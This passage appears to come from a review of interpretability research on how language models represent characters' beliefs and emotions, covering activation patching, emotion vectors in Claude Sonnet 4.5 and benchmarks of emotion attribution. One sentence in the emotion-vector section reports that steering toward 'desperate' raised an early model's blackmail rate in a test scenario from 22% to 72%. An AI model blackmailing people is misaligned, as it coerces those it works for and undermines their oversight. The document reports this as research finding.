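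The model seems to use much the same directions for Anna's blue and the real red, rather than storing beliefs and facts in separate places. The researchers searched for a small set of directions that controls the answer about Anna. Copying only those directions from a prompt in which Anna believes the cup is red had to change the answer to "red". Across models from three families, these directions had 89–95% as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about belief. In OLMo-2, directions found using questions about reality had 85% as much effect on answers about belief as on answers about reality. Random directions had almost no effect.

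Steele and colleagues call this set of directions a value slot. It holds a colour but does not control whether the colour counts as someone's belief or as a fact. In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour's token could still distinguish perfectly between colours from the clause about Anna and colours from the clause about reality. This is unsurprising, since the words "Anna believes" or "In reality" come just before the colour. The probe result alone would have suggested that the model stores beliefs separately, but the intervention shows that the same directions control the colour in both clauses.

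The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question, using what the researchers call a router. Models usually complete the neutral phrase "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers took activations from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object and colour, such as a belief that a box is green, and copied a few directions from them into the last token of "The cup is". The answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and never to "green". The copied directions therefore determined whose version the model reported, but not which colour it named. When the researchers copied directions from a prompt about reality into questions about Anna, the model answered with the real colour instead of the one she believes. Both changes occurred in every case tested.

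In a separate test, the researchers deleted the router directions from OLMo-2's own activations as it answered. Deleting the belief directions reduced correct answers about Anna from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality directions reduced correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%. Deleting the wrong router's directions, or random ones, had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the model normally relies on the routers than copying activations between prompts, because copied activations can put a model in a state that it would never reach by itself.

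In the blue-cup prompts, the text states what Anna believes. In other prompts, the model has to infer a belief: Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers swapped which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer about Carol's belief switched in 99% of cases. Other models gave almost the same result. Both versions mention the same two colours, and the researchers varied the order of painting independently, so a model could not always be right by picking the latest colour or the original one. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed Qwen's answer and left Mistral-7B's unchanged in 95% of cases.

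Models largely use the same slot for stated and inferred beliefs. In the models without fine-tuning, directions found with one kind of belief had 74–97% of their usual effect on the other. In a behavioural test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also took account of what a character had seen since the text stated their belief. It reported the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw someone repaint the object, and the old colour in 84% of cases when the character missed it.

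### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

A companion paper by Steele and colleagues reports that models use the same slot and router for fiction, the past and counterfactuals. Like beliefs, these can differ from the present facts, so the mechanism may not be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues tested this directly with three tasks that have the same structure.

In the belief task, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third task uses lists in the programming language Python. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list, so later changes to `a` leave it out of date. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.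 Each task has a version in which the belief, photograph or list is out of date and one in which it is current. In the belief task, for example, Alice's belief is current if she watches Bob move the truck.

The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

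effect of a head = (logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer) with the patch − the same difference without it

The "predicted answer" here is the one the model should move toward if the head carries the information being tested. To find heads that register whether a record is out of date, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same right answer. In one prompt, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. In both, she would go to Elm Avenue. If a head carries only the place name, patching it from the first prompt into the second should change nothing. If it carries whether the record is out of date, the same patch should push the answer toward Juniper Lane.

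The main group of heads with this effect, which the researchers call divergence heads, is in layers 29–35. When the researchers changed the right answer but not Alice's awareness, the strongest effects came from retrieval heads, mostly in layers 36–46. The two effects are nearly additive. When the right answer and Alice's awareness both changed, the sum of a head's separate effects correlated with its combined effect at 0.98.

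The same heads matter in all three tasks. The effects of all 1,920 divergence patches correlated at 0.867 between the belief and Python code tasks, 0.851 between the photograph and code tasks, and 0.763 between the belief and photograph tasks. The belief task therefore resembled the code task more than the photograph task. Most heads have little effect in any task, so these correlations mainly reflect a few strong heads.

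To test more directly whether the tasks share a signal, the researchers took the average difference between out-of-date and current prompts in one task and used it as a direction for steering 22 divergence heads in another. The table compares each effect with that of the target task's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on code prompts |
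|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs moved the belief answers slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Transfer to the code task was much weaker, so the tasks share only part of the signal.

These percentages describe changes in logits, which don't always change the answer. In a related experiment, the researchers took the difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories and added it just before the retrieval heads. On true-belief stories, this reduced accuracy from 93% to 64%, while adding a random direction of the same size reduced it to 86%. Subtracting the difference on false-belief stories reduced accuracy only from 97% to 94%. In both cases the retrieval heads shifted their attention toward the other location, so the signal influences where the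 model gets its answer, but other parts of the model evidently contribute too.

In every false-belief story, the right answer is the location mentioned first, so a "divergence" head might only be registering position. The Python task helps to address this flaw because the researchers could vary position independently in the code. The similarities between the divergence heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the code created a copy or a second name (0.85) than with any measure of position (at most 0.21).

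### Is the machinery specific to minds?

The computation is more than recall of familiar false-belief stories. If it were only recall, the relevant heads should have little to do with Python lists, and patching should not produce "beer" in answer to a question about coffee. Sahin and colleagues concede that a very abstract template could still explain their results, perhaps something like "if the record was made before the change, give the old value". Such a rule would work well for the taco-truck story, but it would treat Alice as a record of how things were before the change, much like a photograph.

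Unlike a photograph, Alice might hear about the move from a friend, doubt the friend, or guess that taco trucks go to Juniper Lane at lunchtime. Cases like these would be the natural place to look for machinery specific to minds, but Sahin and colleagues did not test how the heads respond when a character receives several pieces of information in turn. Their search was also better suited to finding what the tasks share than to ruling out parts of the model that respond only to beliefs.

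A model that uses the same heads for people and Python could still have a real theory of mind, because people may reuse general machinery too. To answer a question about Alice or the photograph, a person has to retrieve an old location and ignore the current one. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik compared how young children reason about false beliefs and outdated photographs. Brain imaging is the main evidence for something more specialised in people. The right temporoparietal junction responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. This evidence is disputed, and in 2011 Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

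In people, a brain region that responds more strongly to beliefs could also work alongside general machinery for storing, comparing and retrieving information. So a language model's use of shared machinery doesn't by itself rule out that it represents beliefs. However, neuroscientists have a candidate for the specialised part in people, and these studies haven't identified one in a language model.

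### Small models and short stories

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion, and Sahin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, with similar results. None of these experiments tested a reasoning model, which could work out a character's belief partly in the text it writes rather than entirely in one pass through its layers.

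The stories are a few sentences long and come from a handful of templates. Prakash and colleagues also chose stories for which the model answered the questions correctly, so their experiments explain how the model succeeds on those stories, but not why models fail on altered ones. The characters have names but no age, job or politics, so the experiments can't show what happens when a stereotype about a character conflicts with what that character has seen.

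Models have more trouble tracking beliefs in longer conversations. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on dialogues in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. The researchers copied a model's activations for the dialogue into a second copy of the same model and asked it what each negotiator believed. Its answers were correct at most 28% of the time, whichever layer the activations came from. The best results came from early layers, but activations there are still close to the original words, so the second copy may just have been rereading the dialogue. A model may also fail to use a correct inference. In one example from the paper, a model worked out that its partner wanted firewood and then offered water. It made a suitable offer only when the prompt told it to consider the partner's state of mind.

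## Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a false-belief story, a character's beliefs follow from what the character has seen. Emotions follow no such rule. When two people lose the same job, one may feel relief and the other despair. A model has to learn from examples which feelings usually go with which situations, and how people tend to act when they have those feelings. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines what Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has learned about 171 emotions. The researchers work at Anthropic, which keeps the model's parameters private, so outsiders have had to repeat the work on other models.

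### How the researchers made the vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "worn out". For each emotion, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student who is refused a scholarship or a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

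The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The first version of each vector is a difference between two averages:

vector for "nervous" = average over the nervous stories − average over all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so individual topics, such as fences or scholarships, should have little influence on the result.

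Some unrelated influences remained. To reduce them, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most. They took enough directions to account for half the variation and removed them from each emotion vector v:

cleaned v = v − Σ (v · p) p

The sum runs over the neutral directions p, each of length 1, and v · p measures how far v extends along p. The neutral dialogues include both programming questions and ordinary ones, so this step should remove much of the difference between code and prose, for example.

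A vector made this way can serve as a probe that scores each token by how far the token's activations extend in the vector's direction. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their scores from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The same vectors can also steer the model. The researchers asked the model how an unspecified man feels and steered the start of its answer. Each vector made the word for its emotion more likely and other emotion words less likely, so the model seems to use these vectors when it describes someone else. They also affect the assistant's own behavior. In one test scenario, steering toward "desperate" raised an early version's blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

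### Evidence that the vectors follow meaning

The researchers wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Another has a job interview tomorrow and keeps imagining how it could go wrong. Each emotion's vector generally scored highest on the message meant to suggest that emotion. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that the vectors respond to surface cues such as the words "eviction" and "unemployed". Barenholtz's word averages also matched many unseen stories to the right emotion.

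A stronger test changes only one number in the message. The researchers varied X in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and measured the scores at the colon that opens the assistant's turn, just before the reply. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous.

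In another version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. At the digit that differs, the emotion scores show no clear difference in the early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" score is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is widest just before the reply. The digits 1 and 8 have no emotional associations of their own, so the model must have combined the number with the drug and the unit.

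However, this user isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the score reflects an assessment of the situation, not the feeling the speaker expresses. Anyone who used the vector to detect frightened users would get this one wrong. The Tylenol test is good evidence that the vectors follow the meaning of a message, but it also clearly shows that a correct reading of a message can give the wrong emotion for its writer.

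Two further tests show how context changes the scores from layer to layer. When a user reports "not feeling" an emotion, the early layers respond to the emotion word about as strongly as if the user did feel it, but the score drops to nearly zero by the late layers. In the other test, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The party description gets similar scores in both versions in the early layers, but in the late layers the "happy" score stays higher after "good", especially just before the reply.

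### The match with human ratings

Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Rage and gloom are both unpleasant, but rage is much higher in arousal.

The researchers looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most from one another. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of people, positions along the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.)

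These figures are less impressive than they look. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result a sanity check and expected that much simpler word embeddings might show a similar structure. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tried to replicate the result in the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which was pretrained but not trained as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the same design and followed the original method as closely as possible.

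| Measured in | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds of the way through | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 31 of 46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-27B, static token embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |

More than half of the valence correlation is therefore present before Gemma's layers process the words. The arousal correlation depends much more on what the layers add. Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as a successful replication because it appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions, whereas the valence result held across layers and with smaller sets of emotions. This Gemma model was never trained as an assistant, so assistant training can't have produced the structure.

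Arousal scores also depend on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. For valence, the best layer's correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. For arousal, neither model exceeded 0.21 on the stories by Apertus, but they reached 0.45 and 0.41 on the stories by Gemma. Each set had only nine stories per emotion, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, part of Claude's arousal score may come from how vividly Claude writes about intense feelings. That would also explain why a different model reading Claude-written stories scored almost the same.

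### Whose emotion the model represents

The assistant's reply often needs a different tone from the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for such a reply, including one from a user who has decided to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The correlation between emotion scores at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply was only 0.11. The "loving" score rose at the start of the reply in all eight cases. Scores at the start of the reply also predicted its emotional content better (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

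The model can therefore separate a user's emotion from the tone of its answer. The researchers chose messages for which they expected the two to differ, so the figure of 0.11 doesn't show how separate they usually are. If a user shares good news and the assistant answers cheerfully, the two sets of scores should be much closer.

To find out how the model distinguishes between speakers, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. For each speaker's emotion, they then made one set of vectors from the person's turns and another from the assistant's turns, giving four sets in all.

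The vectors for the user's emotion during the user's turns were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The model thus has one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party, and each set is much the same for the user and the assistant. The two directions for a given emotion are nearly orthogonal, so a high score on one implies little about the score on the other. Dialogues between two characters with ordinary names gave very similar directions. The researchers found no set reserved for the assistant or the user, though they can't rule one out.

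To read a user's emotion from a model, a researcher needs to use different directions depending on who is speaking. While the model processes the sleepless user's message, nervousness should appear along the present-speaker direction. Once the assistant starts to reply, the user becomes the other speaker, and the present-speaker direction would show the warmth of the reply. A researcher who kept using that direction might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the user's nervousness. The original vectors, made from stories, are closer to the present-speaker set.

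The other-speaker vectors seem to represent both the other person's emotion and a reaction to it. When the researchers greeted Claude neutrally and steered it with the other-speaker vector for "angry", it apologised. With the one for "afraid", it offered reassurance. Some of the steered replies were barely coherent, and in one the assistant introduced itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership. But the similarities between vectors also suggest a mixture. The other-speaker vector for "angry" is closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", and the one for "nervous" is closest to "impatient" and "grumpy". These similarities are modest, at most 0.36, where 1 means identical directions. They may also come partly from the dialogues, since the model that wrote the dialogues may have done so more convincingly when the two assigned emotions fitted together.

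The model can also track which of two people in a text feels which emotion. The researchers wrote 16 short texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. When a word such as "her" refers to the calm person, the "calm" score is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stays low. This resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced for beliefs, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't trace the attention heads involved, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Because the texts state both emotions outright, they don't test whether the model can work out what someone feels.

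### What "locally operative" means

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotions their vectors track as "locally operative," meaning those that matter most for processing the current phrase or predicting the next few words. These emotions may differ from what a person in the conversation feels over a longer period. For example, if Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor during a conversation, the vectors track the sailor's fear and may track the tone of the conversation again afterwards.

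Human moods usually last longer than that. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors would mostly reflect the cheerful sentence. The model can still use the bad news, because attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens whenever they become relevant. It therefore has less need to keep a person's mood active at every token.

### The failed search for a lasting emotion

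The researchers also looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotion, present at every token even when the speaker hides the emotion or talks about something else. They assembled dialogues and stories covering 15 emotions and five kinds of situation, each opening with a description of how a character feels. They trained a single probe to identify that emotion from the model's activations during the character's own words, and tested it on a held-out 10% of the examples. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

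| What the character does after the opening description | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 76.0% |
| Has a neutral conversation about something else | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that, despite these strong figures, the probe had probably learned quirks of its training examples and not a general representation of hidden emotions. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

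The differences between the rows support this conclusion. In four of the five situations, a model wrote the character's words after being told the true emotion, and it may have left traces of that emotion in the wording even when told to hide it. For the neutral conversations, the researchers used existing dialogues and had a model write only the opening description, so the character's words couldn't reveal the emotion. Accuracy on these conversations was about half that of the other situations. It was still well above chance, but the opening description names the emotion, and attention can carry that information forward. The probe also did better on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, which is odd if it was detecting the emotion.

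Despite the negative result, the model may still have a lasting representation of a person's mood. The researchers suggest that it may take a form that a linear probe can't read, or that the model may leave the information in earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention. The result does show why a high score on held-out examples from the same source as the training data isn't enough, since testing the probe on unrelated documents revealed a problem that the first test had missed.

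The search did find something more specific, a set of vectors that represent what the researchers call emotion deflection. They respond when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, as when someone who has every reason to be angry says "I am not angry". The vectors were made from dialogues such as one in which a character called Cameron has been passed over for promotion and is privately desperate, but talks about it calmly with a colleague. They have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

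Steering toward deflected sadness had a different effect from steering away from ordinary sadness. In one prompt, David's grandmother has died, and a friend asks how to help. When the researchers steered toward deflected sadness, David answered, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." When they steered away from ordinary sadness, David was "really excited". The model can therefore represent that a person is hiding an emotion, at least while the person is hiding it. The deflection vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret.

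### How other models infer emotions

Research on open models broadly supports these findings. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, compared the distances between emotion representations in three models from different developers and found the same organisation by valence and arousal. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found a small set of emotion directions that carried over to eight real-world datasets in five languages, so such directions aren't limited to stories that a model has written.

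Models seem to rely mainly on their middle and later layers to choose the right emotion for a text. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that it builds on. Tak and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers had the most influence on models' emotion judgments. Wang and colleagues traced circuits, groups of components that work together, and used them to control the emotion in a model's writing.

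Shu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, so it is easier to interpret than a single neuron. The researchers gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and had each model choose one of six emotion words for each text. They then switched features off one at a time to see which affected the answer.

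On average, about 250 features per model accounted for much of the effect, and features closer to the output had more influence. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while switching off those in the final layers changed up to about 80%.

The models identified some emotions much less accurately than others. Average F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrongly applied labels, were between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise. Fear depends on a few strong features, while disgust depends on many weak ones, which are often active together with the features for anger. When the researchers copied disgust features into the processing of another text, the model often changed its answer to anger instead of disgust.

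The researchers then trained one multiplier for each feature without changing the model's own parameters. This raised the score for disgust to 0.68 and for surprise to 0.47, so the models had more information about these emotions than their answers showed. A similar gain remained after the researchers removed texts with words or phrases closely tied to one label, so the improvement didn't depend only on those words. But the overall gain was 0.10 on the original texts and only about 0.05 on two other datasets, so some of the original gain probably came from fitting the first set of labels. Some answers counted as confusing disgust with anger may also be correct, since a person who reports disgust may be angry as well.

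### Fine distinctions

Finding 171 vectors doesn't show that Claude sharply distinguishes 171 emotions in everything it reads, because averaging the stories for 171 words will always produce 171 vectors. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) examined how finely seven small open models separate emotions in ordinary writing, using 36,308 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral.

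The researchers first grouped the models' activations by similarity, without using the comments' labels. In every model, the activations divided most clearly into two groups, which largely matched positive and negative emotions. Comments with closely related labels tended to end up together. For example, fear and nervousness were one of the three most closely mixed pairs in every model.

The activations still contained the finer information. Probes reached an F1, averaged over the labels, of 0.36 to 0.40 on all 28 labels and 0.62 to 0.65 on four broad ones (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). When the models had to choose from the 28 labels themselves, the best scored 0.29. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled comments and the models were given no examples. Still, the result fits the finding on disgust that a model's answer can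 leave out distinctions that its activations contain.

Iyer and colleagues call this overcompression, but they judge it only against the dataset's labels. Annotators agreed relatively little on nervousness, which had only 85 comments, so people may not separate it from fear any more cleanly than the models do. All seven models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones may make finer distinctions. For the sleepless user, the results suggest that a small model's activations will separate a bad feeling from a good one much more clearly than nervousness from dread.

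### What a model's own stories can't show

Claude both wrote and read the stories used to derive the Anthropic vectors, so the vectors capture Claude's concept of each emotion, including the conventions it follows when it writes fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues published five sample stories for each of 12 emotions. In four of the five about surprise, a character's jaw goes slack or mouth opens. Characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five about nervousness, one about guilt and one about desperation. Many real people keep their mouths closed when surprised, and a nervous user may type two flat sentences that don't mention any physical signs.

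Hollowell's replication has the same limit, although it used Gemma to process the stories Claude wrote. Hollowell describes the result as a property of how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. The match with human ratings doesn't remove the limit either, because people were rating emotion words. A model can learn that fear is unpleasant and intense and still be wrong about whether a particular person is afraid.

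Averaging also hides variation within an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's consistent, discrete representations fit poorly with evidence that the same human emotion can have different neural signatures. Some of that consistency comes from the method, which reduces 1,200 stories to a single direction. One person may pace when nervous and another may go quiet, and a vector made from the average story may represent neither well.

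To show that a vector correctly represents people's emotions, researchers would need an independent record of what those people felt. The self-reports that Shu and colleagues used come closest, but their study covered different models and only six emotions. No one has published a comparable test of the Anthropic vectors, so it isn't known whether Claude's "nervous" score is any higher for users who are nervous than for users who merely write about situations that usually make people nervous.

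## How models attribute emotions to people

Researchers have often tested what models write about people's feelings, and the results depend heavily on where the right answer comes from. Models usually match or beat people when it comes from a theory, a group of experts or a majority vote. They do much worse when it comes from the person who had the feeling, though human readers also struggle with this.

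### Scores on emotional-intelligence tests

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with multiple-choice tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

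| What the test asks | Where the right answers come from | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone feels in a short situation | A theory of emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone feels in a longer story | Theory and earlier studies | 85% | 67% |
| What would most help someone in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| What you would think after a setback at work | Research on healthy and unhealthy ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
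| What you would do about another person's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two tests ask what someone feels. The last two ask test-takers about themselves, which makes the comparison with models less fair. Suppose your boss ignores a project you have just finished and complains about the ones you neglected. If you admit you would brood over it, you lose points, whereas a model only has to recognise that brooding is unhealthy.

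The choice of human comparison group also matters. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models with psychology students on the first test in the table. GPT-4o scored 80%. The students scored 71%, which is 11 points above the original validation sample, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the same as the students. The paper also reports perfect scores for three models on stories about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, but it compared them with children.

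Some of the models may have seen the questions in training, since the full lists for three of the five tests are available online. Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because they did best on the coping test, whose questions Schlegel and colleagues could not print for copyright reasons. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which were about as hard overall as the originals in trials with 467 people. The model had evidently learned what a typical emotional situation looks like and which answer psychologists would accept.

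### Why the typical answer wins

The accepted answer for Alfonso is relief. It comes from appraisal theory, in which emotions depend on how a person evaluates an event against their goals and expectations. But a real Alfonso might feel hope because he wants the supervisor's job, or regret because the supervisor had protected him from someone worse. The question doesn't include such details, so the best anyone can do is choose what most people would feel, and a good template is enough for that.

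Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, made this harder by stating the character's goals. In one story, Amy applies to a local state college and a private one. The versions differ in which college she wants to attend and whether she thinks she can influence the decision or thinks it is mostly luck. In every version, one college accepts her and the other rejects her, so a model has to combine the outcome with what Amy wanted and can't succeed by linking "rejected" with disappointment.

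The researchers built 1,280 questions in this way and collected about 20 human answers to each. Some questions gave the goals and the outcome and asked for the emotion, while others gave the emotion and asked for what was missing. The answer most people chose counted as correct. A person's score was how often they agreed with the majority of the other participants.

People inferring emotions in stories like Amy's agreed with the majority 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Claude was better than people at inferring whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) but worse at inferring whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking models to reason step by step raised agreement by about 7 points on average.

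This is good evidence that models can work out how a stated goal changes a feeling, but weaker evidence that they understand emotions better than people do. The answer key is the majority's answer, so typical answers score well. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would be nervous before a certain interview and the other 30 would be excited. A model that always answers "nervous" scores 100% against this key, while the same 100 people, each answering for themselves, average 70%. If the model is scored against what each person would feel, it also gets 70%, and it is wrong about all 30 people who would be excited.

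An answer key based on theory has a different weakness, which is that people may disagree with it. Gandhi and colleagues first labelled each story using appraisal theory. When people inferred emotions in the stories about safety and surprise, they agreed with those labels only 41% of the time, but with one another 69% of the time. The researchers therefore replaced the theoretical labels with the majority's answers. This also casts some doubt on the human score of 60% in the first row of the table, since that test's answers come from the same family of theories. Some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable ones that the theory doesn't predict, and models may do well partly because their training data includes the theory.

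Even when the answer key comes from people who labelled real dialogue, a very simple strategy can score well. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examines four standard collections of dialogues with emotion labels. In the largest, DailyDialog, 83% of the remarks are labelled "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral", whatever the dialogue, would be right 83% of the time.

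### What readers see and what writers report

A model that has learned typical reactions should agree more with observers than with the people they observe, because observers also rely on what is typical. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used texts labeled by both the author and an outside reader, and found that GPT-4's answers were closer to the reader's. *CAREBench* (2026) extends the design to 500 personal stories, each labeled by its author and five readers.

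However, a model that agrees less with authors than with readers may still do as well as a human reader. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to submit their own social media posts, 729 in total, and mark which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

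The models had an F1 of 0.40 against the authors' labels, compared with 0.32 for readers from the author's own group and 0.28 for other readers. The models scored higher than the same-group readers because they found 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, while those readers found only 29%. Precision was similar, since about 38% of the emotions that each named were ones the author had marked.

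Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. The researchers combined labels by majority vote, which discards any emotion that only one reader noticed, and people generally agreed with one another less than the models did. The posts' authors also marked the emotions they thought their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing. But all the scores are low, so a label that several readers or several models agree on is a poor substitute for asking the author.

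A more recent model hasn't clearly solved the problem. *AttuneBench* (2026) compares models' answers with those of the human participant in each conversation. GPT-5.5 had the highest emotion F1 of any model, at 0.141 over 200 conversations. Three human annotators scored between 0.168 and 0.192, but they labelled only seven conversations, too few to show that people do better.

Self-reports can also favour typical answers, depending on how researchers collect them. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) criticises a well-known collection from the 1990s in which people described an experience for each of seven named emotions. Someone asked to describe a time they felt fear will probably choose a clear case, so a model could do well on the collection without being able to recognise fear in an ordinary message.

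### People who label their own recordings

Psychologists have a stricter method for conversations, and Lewis and colleagues used a version of it with the new mothers. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* describes the original, which William Ickes and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Two people talk on camera, and one of them then watches the recording and reports what they were thinking and feeling. Other people try to guess those thoughts and feelings. Researchers traditionally call the guessers' score empathic accuracy, though some now prefer "inferential accuracy" because people can also use the skill against others, for example to win money at poker.

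In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) tested empathic accuracy using people's emotional stories about their own lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read only the transcripts, while 127 students either read the transcripts or watched the videos, which added facial expressions and tone of voice. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

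This is the strongest evidence here that models can tell how a particular person feels, because the stories were real and personal. But a model's accuracy could come mostly from knowing how people generally feel about bereavement or a wedding, much as the students relied on what new mothers tend to think. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's answer about one storyteller with the reports of others who told similar stories, as Lewis and colleagues did with the mothers' thoughts.

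*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) shows how much the timing and setting of a self-report matter. It uses two sets of recordings. In one, people gave an unacted monologue and rated their own feelings straight afterwards. In the other, actors performed conversations and later rated themselves while watching the recordings. The table shows agreement with these self-ratings of valence and arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

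| Recordings | Rating | Outside observers | gpt-oss-20B, from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real monologues | Valence | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Real monologues | Arousal | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Acted conversations | Valence | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Acted conversations | Arousal | 0.56 | 0.24 |

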